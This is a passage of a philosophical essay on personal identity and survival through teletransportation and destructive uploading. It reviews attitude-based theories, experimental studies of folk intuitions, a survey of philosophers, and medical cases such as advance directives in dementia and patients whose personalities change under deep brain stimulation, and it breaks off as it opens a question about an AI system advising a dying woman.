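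Miller's other proposal, prudential relativism, seems more promising. On this view, "I" refers to the present stage, whose attitudes settle which later stages count as its future. Before the therapy, Maggie is right that she wouldn't survive the journey. She should refuse the therapy, because it makes her more likely to take the journey, which would kill her given her present attitudes. If she has the therapy, her later self is equally right to look forward to the journey, and should refuse any treatment that would change her back. There is no fact, independent of anyone's attitudes, about what Maggie should do.

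Baron and Van Dyke reply that this doesn't help the person who has to choose. Audrey could always see what she should do from her old point of view and from her new one, but she wanted to know which to take. The reply is convincing for Audrey, since they describe her as torn, but less convincing for Maggie, who can reason only from the attitudes she already has. Miller, in *Assessor Relative Conativism*, likewise says that people deciding for themselves can give priority to their own perspective.

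Kovacs reaches a similar result through his theory of "I". Suppose a traveller thinks the machine will kill her, and the woman who steps out thinks she has survived. Kovacs names three overlapping objects: Perisher, which ends in the machine; Survivor, which exists before and after the journey; and Reborn, which begins at the far end. The traveller's "I" refers to Perisher, so "I won't survive this" is true. The arriving woman's "I" refers to Survivor, so "I made it" is also true. She would be mistaken only if she said "I was wrong to think I would die", because the earlier thought was about Perisher and was correct.

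Since the traveller's "I" has a definite reference, she can know whose interests are at stake before she decides anything. But therapy can't help her, because it can't make Perisher last any longer. It can only make later uses of "I" refer to something else. Anyone who fears the machine as Maggie does may think the manufacturers are selling only that change in reference.

### When the upload claims the past

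Attitudes can also change after the event. Suppose that Ruth is dying and agrees to a destructive upload so that her children will have someone to talk to. Her concern for her own future is tied to her body, and she says goodbye to them believing that she won't wake up. The upload wakes, remembers the goodbye and tells the children that she needn't have been afraid. It feels guilt about Ruth's old quarrels and pride in her work, as people do about their own pasts.

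The rule of the moment implies that Ruth died and that the upload is mistaken. The rule of equal perspectives implies that Ruth died relative to the attitudes she had and survived relative to the upload's. Under Miller's prudential relativism, Ruth and the upload are each right relative to their own attitudes. An awkward consequence is that if Ruth spent all her savings before the scan, she did nothing imprudent relative to her own attitudes, but the upload can justly complain that she failed to plan for her future.

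The philosopher Dean Zimmerman proposed a variant of Johnston's 1989 theory that would favour the upload. As Johnston explains it, God could create someone who looks back on a dead person's life with the kind of concern people have for their own pasts, and that concern would make the new person a later stage of the one who died. In the same way, the upload's guilt and pride could make it a continuation of Ruth, even though she expected the scan to be the end. The variant would need some limit, such as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's conditions on self-directed attitudes, to stop the woman who sincerely believes she is Shakespeare from counting as a continuation of him just because she feels strongly enough about his life.

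Johnston objects that Zimmerman's variant makes the number of people in the past depend on what happens later. On this variant, if the upload later claims Ruth's life as its own, there were two people in her bed before the scan, one who was going to end with her body and one who was going to survive. If the technicians never switch the upload on, only the first was there. Johnston thinks the number of people who exist at a time should depend only on facts up to and including that time, and he rejects Lewis's account of fission for the same reason.

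Some facts about the present depend on the future, such as whether a baby is a future president. But the number of people in a maternity ward seems different, since a doctor needs to know now how many patients she has. The objection is especially strong if the upload is unsure for a week after it wakes, because on Zimmerman's variant nobody could know during that week how many people had been in Ruth's bed.

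Kovacs can meet the same objection by saying that the upload's belief changes only what its "I" refers to, since Survivor was already in the bed before the scan. But Johnston's objection was about people, and Kovacs can keep the number of people fixed only if Survivor was already a person while Ruth's "I" still referred to Perisher. He is willing to accept that more than one person may be in your chair, thinking your thoughts. Zimmerman's variant could borrow this answer, but the upload's concern would then no longer make Ruth survive the scan. It would only make the upload's "I" refer to something that already existed, and Ruth would still have been right to say goodbye.

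The table below covers teletransportation and destructive uploading, which are assumed to preserve psychological but not bodily continuity. "Body" and "mind" mean the kind of continuity the person's concern follows, and "after" refers to whoever steps out or wakes up.

| Before | At the event | After | Rule of the moment | Rule of equal perspectives | Zimmerman's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
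| Body | Body | Body | She dies | She dies by every set of attitudes | She dies |
| Body | Mind | Mind (Audrey) | She survives | She dies by the attitudes before, and survives by those at the event and after | She survives |
| Body | Body | Mind (Ruth) | She dies | She dies by the attitudes before and at the event, and survives by those after | She survives |
| Mind | Body | Mind (Audrey, if she panics) | She dies | She dies by the attitudes at the event, and survives by those before and after | She survives |
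| Mind | Mind | Body | She survives | She survives by the attitudes before and at the event, and dies by those after | She survives only if her earlier, forward-looking concern is enough |
| Mind | Mind | Mind | She survives | She survives by every set of attitudes | She survives |

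## How stable and definite are people's beliefs about their own survival?

Audrey's concern for her future changes between January and July, but on any given day it clearly follows either her body or her mind. Theories that give attitudes a role in survival work best if real people's concern is as definite as hers. Someone who thinks of her body when she imagines pain, and of her memories when she wonders who she is, may have attitudes that support both answers about whether she would survive the teletransporter, or neither. Philosophers and psychologists have tested how definite people's views are, mostly through online studies in which American volunteers were paid less than a dollar each to read short stories about transplants and scanners.

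### One operation, two descriptions

In 1970 Bernard Williams described a single operation in two ways, as Tierney, Howard and colleagues recount in *How Many of Us are There?* In one description, surgeons exchange the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Someone will then torture one of the two resulting people, and A must choose beforehand which body that person will have. It seems sensible for A to pick his current body, because whoever wakes up in the other one will remember being A. In the other description, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace all your memories and traits with false ones. This doesn't seem to make the torture any less frightening, even though A's body goes through exactly the same thing in the exchange.

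Williams trusted the fear more than the choice, and so favoured bodily continuity. He also suspected that telling one story about A and the other about "you" made a difference.

Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, asked ordinary people whether someone survives the loss of his memories. One group read that surgeons had transplanted the brain of a man called Jim, and rated from 0 to 9 whether the recipient was still Jim. The average rating was only about two points higher when Jim's memories had survived the transplant, and neither average was far from the middle of the scale. Another group read about Jerry, who would lose all his memories and then have painful injections. When required to answer yes or no, 72 per cent said that Jerry would feel the pain. But in a further study, over 80 per cent rejected the statement that a future person could be you without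 having any of your memories. Contrary to Williams's suspicion, telling the stories about "you" instead of about someone else did not change the pattern.

The last two results conflict, because Jerry can feel the pain only if he still exists without his memories. Different people answered the two questions, so each person could have been consistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least 52 per cent of people would have given both answers, because 72 plus 80 is 52 more than 100.

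Tierney and colleagues looked for the same split in practical decisions. Participants first read a passage stating either that a person's core identity changes a great deal around the end of college or that it hardly changes at all. Then 182 of them imagined having cheated in an exam either a week or a year ago. Those who had read about great change thought they deserved less punishment for the year-old offence. Another 132 people imagined having a root canal, and the passage had no detectable effect on how anxious they felt. The researchers think this is because people can imagine sitting in a rocking chair at eighty, or being in pain, without thinking about their future character. That is plausible, but the experiment divided 132 people into four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

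### A very undemanding idea of survival

Latham, Miller and colleagues, in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, repeated Williams's stories with more people and found no contradiction. They recruited 1,517 participants and kept the 733 who followed the instructions and passed the comprehension checks. Each read one of eight stories, in which doctors either moved the reader's brain into a new body or wiped it to prevent an infection. The operation either succeeded or failed, and painful injections sometimes followed. Participants then said whether they would survive, or whether they would feel the pain. Most people said yes in all eight stories, even when the brain in the new body had none of their memories, beliefs or traits, though failure lowered the number in some of the stories.

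In a second round, with 1,109 people, Latham and colleagues tried to weaken this result. They told some participants that no stream of consciousness would connect them to whoever woke up. For others, they replaced the doctors, who might seem to be vouching for the patient's survival, with scientists who did not care whether the patient survived. They also gave the person who woke up a new name, to make it easier to imagine that this was someone new. Most people still said they would survive. The new name reduced agreement in only one story, and 62.5 per cent said they were the person with the new name.

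One explanation is that people believe in something like a bare soul, which can survive without memories. Latham and colleagues also suggest that people use several concepts, including a minimal one for whether someone survives and a richer one for whether she is responsible for past actions. A person with these concepts could say that she would survive everything in Williams's stories, although some of it would be a poor way to survive.

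The wording may explain part of the result. "Do you survive the procedure?" can be read as a medical question, so someone could say yes and mean only that the patient would leave the operating theatre alive. In the transplant stories the brain itself survives, so a reader who thinks she goes where her brain goes had a reason to say yes whatever happened to her memories. People who had to answer yes or no also couldn't report that they had no idea.

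### One man on two planets

Irene's two uploads each call the other a copy, but many people might say she is in both Oslo and Lima. Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* reports six experiments about a man called Derek. In most of them, he steps into a teletransporter on Earth. His house is then empty, and one man appears on Venus and another on Mars. In one experiment, surgeons instead put each half of his brain into a new body.

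| Experiment | People | Said that Derek acted in both places | Placed Derek in both | The two at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting his wife and mother | 100 | 70% | 56% | Apart |
| Two half-brain transplants | 101 | 73% | 51% | Apart |
| Fetching clothes or children | 101 | 78% | 81% | One man on Earth |
| Staying a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | One man on Earth |
| Gaining or losing weight | 100 | 77% | 88% | One man on Earth |
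| Shorter story with exact times | 100 | 70% | 79% | One man on Earth |

Half the participants read about one traveller and the other half read about two. The percentages in the first, second and last rows cover only those who read about two.

Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary judgements do not follow the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time, but their stories make this less certain. In the last four, a single man arrives back on Earth holding both the things Derek wanted. Parfit had already allowed that one person might divide his mind to work on two approaches to an exam problem, partly because the two streams of thought soon reunite. In the stories where the two men stay apart, Derek's wife and mother each greet a man as Derek, and only slightly more than half of the participants placed him in both locations. No experiment kept the two men apart without including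 these greetings.

The results fit Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's view, on which the same-person relation can link someone to two successors. The results also make it harder to use ordinary attitudes to settle which of two uploads is the original, since many people seem content to say that both are.

### Still the same person, or just like him?

Other studies suggest that people care less about memory than about character. In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked whether someone would still be the same person after various changes. People thought that becoming less honest or empathetic would do more to make someone a different person than losing memories or changing preferences would. If these judgments are about survival, a theory based on attitudes might imply that a man dies when he becomes cruel.

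Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom replied in 2018 that such questions measure similarity. If Jim loses his conscience in an accident, people may say he isn't the same person, but they don't think his debts have been cancelled or that he needs a new passport. The questions encourage this reading because they describe Jim before the accident, say what "he" is like now, and then ask whether he is the same person. *One—But Not the Same* points out that using a single pronoun throughout a story already commits the speaker to the whole story being about one person.

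Other evidence also supports the critics. Joshua Knobe found that people tended to agree that the man after the accident is in one sense clearly still Phineas Gage, but ultimately not truly Phineas at all. Lithuanian has different phrases for being one and the same thing and for being exactly alike. Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, used these phrases to explain the distinction to participants, who were then more willing to say that a man who had lost his memories was the same person. Kevin Tobia (2015) found that people's judgments of identity depend on whether someone changes for the better or for the worse, as well as on how much he changes. This shows that people are not simply measuring similarity, but it doesn't show that they think anyone has died.

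Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, designed a study to answer Starmans and Bloom. They reasoned that people have special duties to a brother or a wife because of who that person is, so the duties should remain if a change only makes the person less like their old self. Each of 290 participants named someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version nothing else changed, in another both patients lost their memories, and in another both lost their moral conscience. With no other change, 76 per cent said that the patient with their loved one's brain was their loved one. That fell to 63 per cent when the patients had lost their memories and 51 per cent when they had lost their conscience. When there was only enough medicine for one patient, 23 per cent would save neither if both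 had lost their conscience, compared with 5 per cent if both had lost their memories.

In a second study, 288 people instead decided whether to nurse one of the patients at home. This time the kind of loss made no significant difference to which patient they thought was their loved one, and Everett and colleagues could not explain why.

Even the first study is a weak answer to the criticism. Someone might refuse to save a man without a conscience while being sure that he is her brother. People would also save a patient they do not believe is their loved one. When the patient had lost his memories, 63 per cent said that he was their loved one, but 86 per cent would have saved him. Duties evidently do not always match judgements of identity, so a change in one is poor evidence of a change in the other.

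### What philosophers think

One might expect philosophers who have studied these cases to have more settled views. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers 2023). The figures below, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, include respondents who only lean towards an answer.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers | Number answering |
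|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, using new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

On the general question of personal identity, 44 per cent favoured a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further fact. So noticeably fewer philosophers think people survive uploading than accept a psychological view, which seems the most likely to allow it. Some may reject survival because they doubt that an upload would be conscious. One respondent on PhilPeople rejected the question because a digital emulation could not replace a brain, which is a view about technology rather than identity.

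About 7 per cent of the philosophers surveyed said that there is no fact of the matter about whether people survive the teletransporter, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). The survey did not offer conventionalism as an answer on personal identity, but respondents could write in their own. One respondent, whose answers appear in PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, wrote in the conventionalism of Miller, Braddon-Mitchell and West, and accepted that people survive both teletransportation and uploading.

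The survey also offers some evidence about stability. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net changes. If ten people had come to believe that teletransportation kills the traveler and ten others had stopped believing it, the total would have stayed the same.

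Much less is known about how the public sees uploading. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, describe the public as an understudied audience for such technologies. Even a good survey of who would agree to be uploaded would not show who expects to survive it, because someone can agree while expecting to die, as Ruth did for her children's sake.

### One self-concept or several?

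Tierney and colleagues infer from the conflicting answers that people have at least two conceptions of themselves, and tentatively defend the view that there are two corresponding kinds of personal identity. Hannah Tierney later proposed that several selves overlap in each of us, and that we could mark them with subscripts. On that view, Dave's sisters might both be right, because a psychological Dave has survived the upload and a bodily Dave has not.

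In *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, Register accepts that a person's self-concept partly determines what she is, but denies that the evidence reveals more than one self. He thinks each person has a single, complicated self-concept, and that different questions bring different parts of it to mind. For example, she thinks of her character when asked about punishment, and of her body or point of view when asked about pain.

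His evidence is that people's answers do not divide as neatly as pluralists say. In an experiment by Blok, Newman and Rips, people were more willing to say that a man was still Jim after a brain transplant than after a transfer of his memories alone, so they were counting the brain as well as the memories. Bartels and Rips found that people preferred to receive benefits before a large psychological change and to bear burdens after it. So character affects how much people care about future experiences, although it had no detectable effect on their anxiety about a root canal.

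Register also explains how one self-concept could settle a hard case. People generally assume they have just one self and try to resolve conflicts in how they think about it. On his view, a woman can survive whatever she would think she could survive if she fully integrated her beliefs about herself. Suppose she believes she needs her body only because she thinks it preserves her first-person point of view. If she learned that this point of view could continue without her body, she would give up the belief that she needs her body. Psychologists have also found that people treat some traits as more important than others and as causes of others, which gives her further reasons to keep one belief over another.

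This improves on counting a person's answers, and it might help the many people who seem to say both that they need their memories and that Jerry doesn't need his. But there may be more than one coherent answer, even for a person who wants only one. The philosophy student whose fears changed with each lecture might have reached a different coherent view if she had heard the lectures in another order. And if Latham and colleagues are right that some people believe in a bare soul, one of them may find, when she integrates her beliefs, that everything else depends on the soul. If there are no souls, her self-concept then picks out nothing. Register says that a full answer requires more research on how people's beliefs about themselves fit together and interact.

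### One answer, none or several

Nobody has measured how often a person's attitudes would support a single answer about whether she survives when body, memory and character are separated. In most of these experiments, each participant considered one story, once. None tested whether people would give the same answer about looking forward to waking up from a scan of their own brain if the case were described differently and they were asked again a year later.

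The figures allow a rough guess at how stable and definite people's beliefs are. About three-quarters of philosophers choose survival or death for the teletransporter, and about four-fifths do for uploading. People who have never thought about the question probably have less definite views, even if they choose an answer when asked. For the loss of all one's memories, Nichols and Bruno's results suggest that at least half of people would give opposite answers to different questions, while those of Latham and colleagues suggest that such conflicts are much rarer. The number of people who have no answer at all is hardest to estimate, because yes-or-no questions don't let them say so, and philosophers who say there is no fact of the matter may still dread the machine.

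How much this matters depends on which attitudes a theory counts. The questions about pain come closest to measuring the anticipation and self-concern that conativists count. Most people in both sets of experiments expected the same person to feel the pain, even after a complete loss of memory. So conativists may fairly often get a single answer in such cases, though few psychological theorists would welcome it. Kovacs's theory counts beliefs, including the widespread belief that memory is necessary, so it has more conflicts to resolve.

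We can't infer much about Dave from either set of results. In the stories about pain, the patient keeps his brain, whereas Dave's upload has no part of Dave's. The closest evidence comes from Weaver and Turri's study, in which 86 per cent of participants who read about a single traveller said that it was Derek who hugged his wife on Venus. But the story called the machine a teletransporter and had his wife greet him happily, and people are used to going along with both in science fiction. Before his scan, Dave would probably have given a clear answer if asked whether he expected to survive. He might have given a different one if asked whether he was afraid of what the upload might feel.

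## How does medicine treat patients whose values or character have changed?

When a patient's values or character change, somebody has to decide which wishes to follow, even though philosophers still disagree about survival. A woman with dementia may be content to live after years of saying she would rather die, and a man with a brain implant may want one treatment while the device is on and another while it is off. Doctors and courts usually treat this as a question of authority, meaning whose decision counts, and assume that the patient is the same person throughout.

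### Margo's happiness

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day. She painted the same picture over and over and loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added a hypothetical to Margo's case. Suppose that years earlier, when her mind was sound, she signed an advance directive, which sets out how doctors should treat someone who can no longer decide for herself. In it, she directed that if she developed Alzheimer's, she should get no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors must either ignore the directive or let a happy woman die.

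Dworkin thinks they should let her die. His argument from autonomy is that we respect people's choices, even foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so the last decision she made when she could remains in force. His second argument is that besides experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a sandwich, Margo has what he calls critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one. He thinks these survive even when she has forgotten them. If she believed that years of dementia would spoil her life, treating her pneumonia would harm her, however much she enjoyed those years.

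Both arguments require Margo to be the woman who signed. Autonomy gives people control only over their own lives, and the signer's critical interests are relevant only if the life at stake is hers. Dworkin assumes that it is. The biological view supports him, since Margo is the same organism as the signer. On the psychological view, the answer depends on how much of the signer's mental life remains.

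### Dresser and Jaworska

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disputes Dworkin's conclusion on grounds of both identity and authority. Drawing on Parfit, she argues that if hardly any psychological links connect Margo to the signer, the signer has no more right than anyone else to decide what happens to Margo. Her other objections would hold even if the two were the same person. Many people take life a day at a time and have no settled view of how the whole should go. People who sign directives often know little about what living with dementia is like, and once they find out, they can no longer change their directives. The current patient also has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys.

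The identity argument has implausible consequences. Directives exist for patients who have changed profoundly, so, as Sarah Molouki observes in the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, if they don't apply to people who are "no longer themselves", they never apply. The argument would also imply that Margo has no claim to the signer's savings and that the signer's children have lost their mother. Dresser's points about authority are more convincing because they don't have these consequences. They give doctors reason to doubt that a form signed in ignorance should outweigh a contented life, even if the patient is the same person who signed it.

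Theories that count a person's own attitudes create a problem for some advance directives. A woman might refuse treatment in the event of dementia because she thinks the later patient "wouldn't be me". If she means this literally, and doesn't anticipate that patient's pleasures and pains as her own, a conativist has to say that her attitudes make that patient somebody else. She would then be asking doctors to let another person die. Her directive has the authority Dworkin gives it only if she dreads dementia as something that will happen to *her*. Most people who sign such directives probably do dread it that way, and "it wouldn't be me" is usually a remark about character.

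In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska assumes that the patient is still the same person and asks what gives her present wishes authority. Dworkin thinks that a patient who cannot grasp her life as a whole has lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska replies that the patient needs only the capacity to value things, which many people keep well into Alzheimer's disease. Valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who wants a sandwich won't think she has lost anything if the craving passes, but someone who values being useful to others would think it a mistake to stop caring about that. She may also be proud when she lives up to the value and ashamed when she doesn't. A patient can value things in this way without remembering last year, and other people can help if she can't work out how to act on her values.

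On Jaworska's view, doctors should follow a patient's present values for as long as she has some, and her earlier wishes may govern once she has only desires. It is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo paints just because it is pleasant, which would be a desire, or because she still thinks painting is worth doing, which would be a value. Doctors can investigate this by watching how she reacts when someone praises the picture or takes it away, so it is a better question for them to ask than whether she is the same person.

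Some Dutch doctors have acted on such directives. In 2016 Marinou Arends, a specialist in elderly care in The Hague, gave euthanasia to a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, following a declaration the woman had written earlier. Arends faced disciplinary and criminal proceedings. The criminal court acquitted her, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may, under strict conditions, follow a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will. Few doctors do so. The review committees' reports, as cited by den Hartogh (2024), list 27 cases of euthanasia in advanced dementia from 2018 to 2023, including nine in 2023.

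### The man who chose mania

Doctors can't bring back the woman who signed Margo's directive to ask what she thinks now, but they can do something close to that with patients who have some kinds of brain implant. In deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Much of the effect fades within hours after the device is switched off.

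Albert Leentjens and colleagues describe a case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after a 62-year-old Dutchman began stimulation for advanced Parkinson's, he was in a manic state that drugs did not relieve. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. They could find no setting in between, so he could live either in a nursing home with a clear mind or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

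The doctors considered him competent only without stimulation, so they asked him to choose while it was off. He chose stimulation and, as he wished, was legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward.

The doctors needed to know only when the patient was able to decide, not whether the manic man and the bedridden man were the same person. This was reasonable, but he was clear-headed only while his physical symptoms were at their worst, which may have made relief seem more urgent to him than it would have in any other state.

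His choice also spared his doctors a harder problem. If he had chosen the nursing home, they would have had to turn down the current in a man who, while manic, might have begged them to leave it on. Dworkin's argument would favour the lucid choice, while Dresser would presumably ask how bad life in bed would be for the man living it.

### Feeling more like oneself, or less

Many patients who receive deep brain stimulation don't regard the person they are without it as their real self. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed and one felt less herself. A woman the researchers call Lea said that the compulsions used to come first, with Lea somewhere behind them, and that now Lea was at the front.

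Some of the thirteen had mixed feelings about how they had changed. Janet had become blunter and less interested in other people, and had lost friends. She didn't much like this, but she thought it was what she was really like, and that the disorder had made her adapt too much to others. So a patient can accept a change as her own without welcoming it, and doctors will miss this if they ask only whether she is happy with it.

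The most dramatic case was that of Adrian, whose disorder began when he was 13. Stimulation removed about 95 per cent of his compulsions, by his own estimate. He spoke of "Adrian-1" before the operation and "Adrian-2" after it, and noticed with interest that his taste in music had moved from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He believed he had become the man he would have been without the illness, partly because he caught himself doing things his father used to do. His wife felt that he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when people were annoyed with him. The doctors tried other settings, but the compulsions came straight back.

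Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017), in *I Miss Being Me*, interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease and heard more about estrangement. The four who had not felt that the disease intruded on their lives reported no estrangement after surgery. Of the thirteen who had, eight reported some, and the other five gave answers too unclear to classify. One woman's estrangement came with a decline. She became manic and impulsive and attempted suicide. Her children said they didn't recognise her, and she said of herself, "it's not the me that went into the surgery". More often the estrangement came with recovery, as it did for another woman, who felt so strong that she tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair.

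None of this shows that anyone stopped existing. Adrian describes his decades of illness as his own, and the woman who misses her old self is talking about surgery she underwent. These patients are answering the characterization question, which asks what makes someone the person she is. De Haan and colleagues found that even the question "Have you changed as a person?" confused people. Some said "yes, completely" and others "not at all" when both meant that the treatment had brought out who they were.

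The interviews also raise a problem for narrative theories. Schechtman has suggested that before the operation, patients and their families could prepare a story in which the coming changes belong to one continuing life. De Haan and colleagues object that "this is a side effect" and "this is who I really am" can each make a good story that fits the observable facts. If a patient's new temper comes from a badly adjusted electrode, she needs the settings corrected more than she needs a better story. One woman felt a sexual desire so unlike her own that it was as if someone else were standing next to her. After her therapist changed the settings, she said, "now it's me again".

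### How good is the evidence?

These studies are good evidence of what patients can experience, but poor evidence of how common those experiences are. De Haan and colleagues chose a varied group, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at describing their experiences, so the figure of 13 out of 18 can't be used to estimate how many patients feel more themselves. Their patients also received behavioural therapy. Gilbert and colleagues spoke to patients one to six years after surgery, so later experiences could have influenced how they described their earlier attitude to the disease.

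Gilbert later led a large literature review, which concluded that ethicists had built a "bubble" of speculation on very little data. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, report its central finding that only eight first-hand studies (12.5 per cent) gave significant support to a link between stimulation and changes in personality or identity. None of the eight had a control group, so the changes might come from patients getting better, or from psychiatric symptoms that the disease had hidden.

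Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem to be rare, but doubt that trials could settle what causes them. If a patient's tremor and her old personality both return when stimulation stops, the stimulation may have changed her personality directly, or relief from the tremor may have changed it. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group whose symptoms had improved just as much without stimulation. Such people are hard to find, because doctors usually offer stimulation only after other treatments have failed. Pugh and colleagues also argue that the cause matters less than it seems, since a patient who feels like a stranger to herself needs help either way. They are right about her care, but the cause matters when she is deciding whether to have the operation, if another treatment would be less likely to change her personality.

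Newer work has not resolved the dispute. A 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, covered 77 texts, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews and only two reported quantitative data. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked Parkinson's patients and their relatives to look back on how treatment had changed the patient. Eleven of 17 patients with stimulators said they had become less conscientious, but so did ten of 15 who had no electrodes and received their medicine through a pump into the gut. This suggests that the disease, the drugs or ordinary ageing could account for much of the change. A study of 49 patients, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, is somewhat reassuring.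 Patients and their care partners rated the traits each patient had most feared losing, and the ratings went up after stimulation.

Patients and relatives often disagree about what has changed. In the study by Scharfenort and colleagues, eight of the 17 patients with stimulators thought they had become more agreeable, while their relatives were more likely to report the opposite. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* found that relatives of 40 patients reported less forethought in the patients three months after surgery. According to de Haan and colleagues, the patients did not report this change. The stimulation may affect the judgment a patient uses to assess it. But relatives have their own reasons for preferring the patient as he or she was before, and Adrian's wife had never known him without his disorder.

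### Two answers from one patient

Doctors first assess whether a patient has the capacity to decide. Under the law of England and Wales, she has it if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and it is assessed separately for each decision, so someone may be able to refuse a blood test but not to choose between two operations. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that if a patient with a brain stimulator seems to lack capacity, doctors should also switch the device to its other state and ask again. This may mean switching it on, since a woman whose stimulator controls her epilepsy may be able to think clearly only when it is running.

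Meier and D'Sa also want doctors to offer the second test to patients who have capacity, because the current may affect which treatment they choose. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With the device off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She understands everything in both states, so doctors can't use the capacity test to decide which preference to follow. Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed.

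| What doctors could do | Reason for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in her usual state | She will probably live with the results in that state | Her usual state may change if the disease gets worse |
| Follow her latest answer | She has had the most time to think | She may have spent only a few hours in the state that produced it |
| Follow her earliest answer | She often gives it in her usual state | She knew least then, and the law lets a competent patient change her mind |
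| Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other | She can respond to her own arguments | It takes a long time, and she always judges from one state or the other |
| Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states | The conflict disappears | She may be left with hardly any choice |

The fourth option seems best when there is time, because it lets the patient think about the disagreement. But it may end with two firm, opposite answers and no neutral state in which she could choose between them. Meier and D'Sa do not rank the options, because they think a general ranking would require a theory of authenticity and of persistence over time. They insist that a competent patient may refuse any switching of her device, and that doctors should warn people before the implant that it could influence their later decisions.

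### From patients to uploads

Nearly all of this also applies to a person whose brain has been altered reversibly. Somebody could ask her in both states, record her reasons and look for an option she accepts either way. If a drug had made Audrey stop fearing the teletransporter, she could wait for the drug to wear off and see whether she still wanted to go. But people can come to treat a device as part of themselves. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, a review of brain-computer interfaces in the care of elderly people, cites interviews in which long-term users felt that their sense of identity was disturbed when a device failed or needed replacing. Switching the device off would put these users in a new state rather than return them to an old one.

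Destructive uploading can't be switched off. Technicians might restart the upload from the original scan, but that would produce an upload that had just woken up, and there would be two if the first were still running. Neither upload could speak for the woman before the scan. Ruth, who didn't expect to survive her scan, could have left a record of her reasons, but she couldn't respond to the upload's reply.

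When the original survives the scan, BioDave and DigiDave can discuss the matter face to face, which a patient with a stimulator can't do with herself. But they have separate futures, and one may lose what the other gains, so a compromise between them would be more like an agreement between two people than one patient's decision.

The capacity test does carry over, since it depends only on what someone can understand and decide. It can settle some questions without a theory of identity. Suppose Dave leaves instructions to delete his upload if it ever gives up writing. A year later the upload has stopped writing, but it is lucid and wants to live. Nobody should delete it, whether or not it is Dave, because if it is, it has changed its mind, as competent patients are entitled to do, and if it isn't, Dave had no right to order its death.

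Identity matters again if the upload is damaged and ends up like Margo, contented but unable to make the decision. Dworkin's case for following the old instructions applies only if the upload is Dave. If Dave died in the scanner, the instructions are someone else's, and Dresser's argument from identity, which seemed far-fetched for Margo, becomes serious. The capacity test also can't settle whether the upload owns Dave's flat or is party to his marriage, because even a fully competent upload may not be Dave.

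Relatives could help with some questions, such as whether the upload has Dave's temper or has become reckless without noticing. Doctors consult a patient's wife about how he has changed, but nobody treats her answer as settling whether he is alive. When Adrian's wife said he was not the man she had married, the hospital adjusted his settings without questioning whether he had survived.

The most useful practice to borrow from medicine may be warning people in advance. Doctors can tell a patient considering a stimulator that it might affect how she later judges it. Someone considering an upload could likewise be told that whoever wakes up will probably believe it has survived, whether or not it has, so she can't rely on its reassurance.

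## Should an AI system defer to people about their own survival?

Ana is a retired teacher with three weeks to live. A clinic has offered her a destructive upload, and she asks an AI system whether she would survive it. Suppose the system can predict what the scan will do to every neuron, which memories the upload will have and how it will behave. The system can warn her that the upload will probably believe it is Ana, but she wants to know whether that belief would be true.

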